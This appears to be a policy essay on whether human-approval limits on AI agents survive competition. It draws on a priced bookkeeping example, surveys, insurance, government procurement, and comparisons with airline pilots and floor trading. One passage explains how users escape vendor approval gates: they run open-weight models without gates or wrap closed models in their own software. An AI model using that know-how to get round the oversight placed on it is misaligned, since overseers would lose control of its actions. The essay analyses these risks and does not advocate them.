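Suppose two firms compete to sell the same bookkeeping service, each paying for half the harm its agent causes. One reviews half its agent's work and has costs of £62.50 a day, while the other reviews nothing and has costs of £50. If customers pay £70 a day, both firms make money. If the second firm cuts its price to £60, it still earns £10 a day, but the first would lose £2.50 a day by matching it.

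The careful firm can drop its review, leave the business, or find customers who will pay more for reviewed work. The last option is hard because customers can't see the review. They see only two sets of accounts that look equally tidy, and one is cheaper. An outside certificate would help if customers trusted whoever issued it.

Companies that sell agents face similar pressure, since a customer who dislikes approval prompts can try a product that shows fewer. Anthropic's decisions to make automatic approval the default and to remove its limit on subagents per session look like results of this pressure. But the prompts were stopping few dangerous commands, so a company with no rivals might also have made approval automatic.

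In February 2025, Google dropped from its published principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons, and gave global competition for leadership in AI as a reason. The pledge restricted uses rather than autonomy, but it was a voluntary limit that had been in place for almost seven years.

Users can also avoid a vendor's limits by downloading an open-weight model, running it on their own or rented computers, and connecting it to an agent program with no approval gates. The resulting agent is somewhat less capable and convenient, so a commercial product's cap restrains users only while they mind that loss more than the interruptions for approval. Customers who buy direct access to a closed model can avoid the vendor's gates as well, because they write the surrounding software themselves.

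A limit is much harder to escape when it is attached to the resource an agent needs. If a bank holds every payment above $500 until a person confirms it, switching models makes no difference. This works for bank accounts, medical records and company networks, all of which have an owner who can refuse access. It works less well for AI research inside a frontier company, where the same company owns the model, the computers and the code.

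### Signs that limits are eroding

Much of the evidence on what ordinary companies do comes from EY and KPMG, accounting and consulting firms that sell advice on controlling AI, so they have an interest in finding both that controls are inadequate and that clients are improving.

EY (2026) says that companies are deploying autonomous systems faster than they build controls for them, and warns about shadow AI, meaning tools that staff use without their employer's approval. In a later EY survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material decisions, and only 6% could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them (EconoTimes, *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings*, 2026). The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show whether firms removed controls or never had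 them.

In an EY poll reproduced by AI Magazine (2026), 97% of technology executives called broad autonomous AI a high or essential priority for staying competitive. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) found that 41% of leaders would consider "token-maxxing", or rewarding employees for using as much AI as possible, sometimes with a leaderboard. An agent waiting for approval uses no tokens, so an employee who wants to climb the leaderboard has a reason to switch approvals off. KPMG warns against the practice, and 22% of the leaders opposed it.

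Staff can also start using AI without breaking policy, because the policy has not been written yet. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners in industries from banking to defence. One of them, in a national government ministry, said that 94% of the staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing its policies. Any limit in those policies will take away something staff already rely on.

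### Signs that they are holding

Other surveys suggest that many firms are keeping people involved. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) describes a Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other technology workers. Their use of agents at work had risen sharply in a year, but most of their organisations still limited what the agents could do alone.

The technology site VentureBeat surveyed readers whose organisations deploy autonomous agents and found that fewer let agents change live software based on automated tests, without human review, or planned to within a year. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that this share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share who expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

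Companies rarely change policy that fast. The two surveys reached separate groups of volunteers, and the August group contained more people with the final say over buying AI. Plumb points out that the fall also appears among those buyers alone, from 88% to 61%, so their larger share can't explain all of it, but other differences between the groups might. In the same month, reported use of OpenAI's evaluation tools almost doubled, from 31% to 59%, so I suspect the August respondents worked at different kinds of companies. Some of the change may still be real, since news of the attack on Hugging Face broke in late July, but the survey didn't include a question about reasons.

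Firms have a practical reason for caution. Of the August respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% said that in the past year an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then failed in front of customers.

Commercial pressure can also lead firms to limit their use of agents. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) cites a KPMG finding that nearly half of business leaders had scaled back AI agents because the agents cost more than they were worth. But a limit that exists only because agents are expensive will disappear when they get cheaper.

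### Did the share of firms with a ban triple?

*Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice* (Blake, 2026) reports the most striking figure against the erosion of limits. It cites a KPMG survey, released in October, in which the share of technology companies barring autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter.

KPMG's publications make that hard to believe. KPMG's page for the third quarter of 2026 gives 49% across all industries and contains neither of Blake's numbers. For the first quarter, Cybersecurity Dive reports 43% across all industries, and KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) gives 64% for technology companies. The June edition of the technology survey, where the 22% should appear, has no figure for this question.

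| Quarter of 2026 | All industries | Technology companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 43% | 64% |
| Second | None given | 22%, according to Blake |
| Third | 49% | 67%, according to Blake |

If the 22% is right, the share of these companies with such bans fell from about two-thirds in spring to less than a quarter in early summer, then returned to two-thirds by autumn. KPMG surveyed 100 technology executives in the second quarter. With samples of that size, chance could easily explain a change from 64% to 67%, but not swings of more than 40 points. It is more likely that the question or the mix of respondents changed, or that the article contains a mistake.

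The survey's results fluctuate a lot. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), four answers about controlling agents each rose by 16 to 19 points in one quarter. The early 2026 question about bans was about how firms would manage risk over the next six to twelve months, so some respondents may have been describing plans.

Without the 22%, the share rose from 43% to 49% across all industries and from 64% to 67% in technology, and either rise could be due to chance. This is still some evidence against rapid erosion, because the share did not fall while the use of agents grew. From the second quarter to the third, the share of firms building, testing or deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%, and the share working with multi-agent systems rose from 6% to 25%.

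A company would count as banning some high-risk uses even if it only forbade agents to dismiss employees and let them do everything else. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) for the second quarter, the most common approach, at 52%, was to have a person check an agent's output without overseeing each action or decision. Many firms seem to be restricting a few dangerous decisions while giving agents more freedom everywhere else.

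### Insurers, large customers and losses

Insurance could make a cap worth keeping. Suppose an insurer charges the bookkeeping firm £3,000 a year if it reviews half its agent's work and £9,000 if it reviews nothing. Dropping review would save the firm £12.50 a day, or about £4,560 a year, which is less than the £6,000 discount, so it would keep the cap. But if a competing insurer offered cover for £6,000 without asking about review, the discount would shrink to £3,000 and the firm would save money by dropping the cap.

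Insurance against hacking offers a precedent. After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers refused to cover a business unless its staff logged in with a second proof of identity. Businesses that had put off this mildly annoying measure for years then adopted it.

Some insurers have chosen not to cover AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. One reason for their caution is that ordinary insurance relies on accidents happening separately. If 10,000 policyholders use the same model, one flaw could bring 10,000 claims in a week. An exclusion leaves a policyholder paying for its own mistakes, which should make it more careful, unless the losses are so large that it would go bankrupt anyway.

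Big customers can impose limits that a supplier would not choose on its own. In April 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of AI in high-impact uses, but allowed waivers. A supplier that builds approval gates for the government can sell them to other customers too.

Commercial pressure can also come from a customer that wants fewer limits. In February 2026, the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, so Anthropic kept its restrictions but lost a very large customer. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, saying that it kept similar limits.

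A firm learns from the losses it suffers after an incident. The Swedish payments company Klarna boasted in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service staff. A year later, its chief executive said that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people again. Investors had to rescue Knight Capital within days of its 2012 trading loss, and it merged with a competitor the next year. Other trading firms tightened their controls but kept trading by computer.

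### Why pilots kept their seats and floor traders didn't

Airliners used to carry a flight engineer, who managed the engines and fuel, alongside two pilots. When manufacturers automated most of the engineer's work, airlines wanted to save the salary, but pilots' unions resisted. In 1981 a task force appointed by President Reagan concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely, and manufacturers left the engineer's seat out of later designs.

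The limit then stopped moving, and American rules still require at least two pilots on every airline flight, however good the autopilot is. Manufacturers have explored leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests, but in 2025 a study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Congress even tightened the rules on pilots after a regional airliner crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in 2009, raising the flying experience that most new co-pilots need from 250 hours to 1,500. Regional airlines complained about the cost for years, but Congress kept the requirement when it renewed the aviation law in 2024.

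By contrast, floor trading at the London futures exchange LIFFE did not survive competition. In the mid-1990s, most trading in futures on German government bonds took place there, with people shouting orders across a pit. A German exchange offered the same contract on screens and had nearly all the business by the end of 1998. LIFFE soon moved its own trading to computers.

The New York Stock Exchange kept people at the centre of trading for longer than its rivals and lost business as a result. According to the SEC, its share of trading in its own listed shares fell from about 79% in January 2005 to about 25% in October 2009. The SEC's 2005 rules had helped those rivals by protecting price quotes that traders could reach automatically and letting orders bypass slower manual ones. In May 2010, share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The SEC's response included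 automatic pauses in trading of individual shares, but computers continued to handle the orders.

Several conditions differed between the two industries:

| Condition | Airline pilots | Trading | AI agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensing | A regulator approves pilots, aircraft and crew size | Brokers need licences, but no law puts a person in each trade | None for most work |
| Accidents | Deadly, public and independently investigated | Costly, mostly for the firms involved | Some public, many known only to the company |
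| Shared rules | Similar in most countries | Favoured fast, automated markets | Few, and mostly not yet in force |
| Number of firms | Two companies make most large airliners | Many traders, who can switch markets instantly | A few frontier companies, but a huge number of users |
| Gain from removing the person | A salary | Speed, which decides who gets the trade | A salary in some jobs, speed in others |

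The two industries differ in too many ways to show which condition mattered most, but I suspect the last one mattered a lot. If a co-pilot costs an airline $200 an hour, that adds about $2.70 per passenger to a two-hour flight with 150 passengers, and the plane arrives no later. In trading, a person who takes ten seconds to respond loses the trade to a computer. A limit can last for decades if it adds only a little to the price, but probably not if it makes the product useless.

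The airline limit is also weaker than it looks. The law has kept two people in the cockpit, but autopilots now do most of the flying on a typical trip. The limit doesn't apply to the rest of the industry either. A development lead at a company that makes airline crew-planning software told Bosch and colleagues that AI generates 22% of the company's production code.

### Where agents meet these conditions

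Limits on AI agents will probably last longest in professions that already require a licence, such as medicine. Utah's pilot of AI in acne care, for example, needed the state's permission. Most office work requires no licence, so regulators can't enforce limits there by withdrawing one.

Licensing can let a state stop one company without stopping the whole industry, as California did with self-driving cars. In October 2023, a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year, so other companies could see what they might lose by being careless. Cruise's competitor Waymo kept its permits and expanded.

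When a plane crashes, independent investigators publish what went wrong, and every airline can learn from it. Some agent accidents have been public, including the attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach, but most of the customer-facing failures in VentureBeat's survey were probably not reported outside the companies where they happened. Compulsory incident reports, which Australia is considering, would bring agents closer to aviation in this respect.

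AI research inside the frontier companies looks most like trading. Speed is the main reason to use agents there, and if Amodei and others are right about the danger, most of the harm would fall on outsiders. Both conditions make a voluntary cap hard to sustain, and Anthropic's decision to wait 14 days while recommending 60 or more for everyone reflects that difficulty. But there are only a handful of such companies, so a shared rule is more practical than it would be for millions of businesses.

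### Could a common rule remove the penalty?

If the law required both bookkeeping firms to review half their agents' work, neither could do the job for less than £62.50 a day. The careless firm could no longer undercut the careful one by charging £60. Customers would pay more, and some would do without the service, but neither firm would lose business to the other by obeying the law.

A firm could still cheat. Skipping review saves it £12.50 a day, so if an inspector checks one day in twenty at random, the fine for each missed day the inspector finds has to exceed £250 to make cheating unprofitable. Inspectors would also need to judge whether the review was real, perhaps by planting bad requests, because otherwise firms would pay people to approve requests without reading them.

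The rule would then face lobbying. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that a firm under a binding legal limit gives up a saving and will lobby to get it back. Without the rule, ten thousand bookkeeping firms would together save about £46 million a year. Outsiders would lose about £137 million, but the loss would be spread over people who mostly don't know one another, and small organised groups tend to lobby better than large scattered ones. Pilots had the support of unions and frightened passengers, but the people whom agents might harm have no obvious equivalent.

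Frontier companies can't just agree on a cap among themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back products may break competition law. They need a government to permit the agreement or impose the rule, and several companies have said they would accept that.

A rule also has to cover the places customers can move to. A British law requiring human traders at LIFFE wouldn't have saved floor trading, since the competing exchange was in Germany, and the law would have stopped LIFFE from switching to electronic trading in time. Aviation avoids this problem because a foreign airline has to satisfy American rules to land in America. Governments could treat customers' agents similarly by applying the cap to any agent that uses a domestic bank account or hospital system, wherever its model runs. But a company that uses agents to build the next model doesn't need access to such systems,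 so unless other countries adopt the same rule, it can do that work abroad and sell the result.
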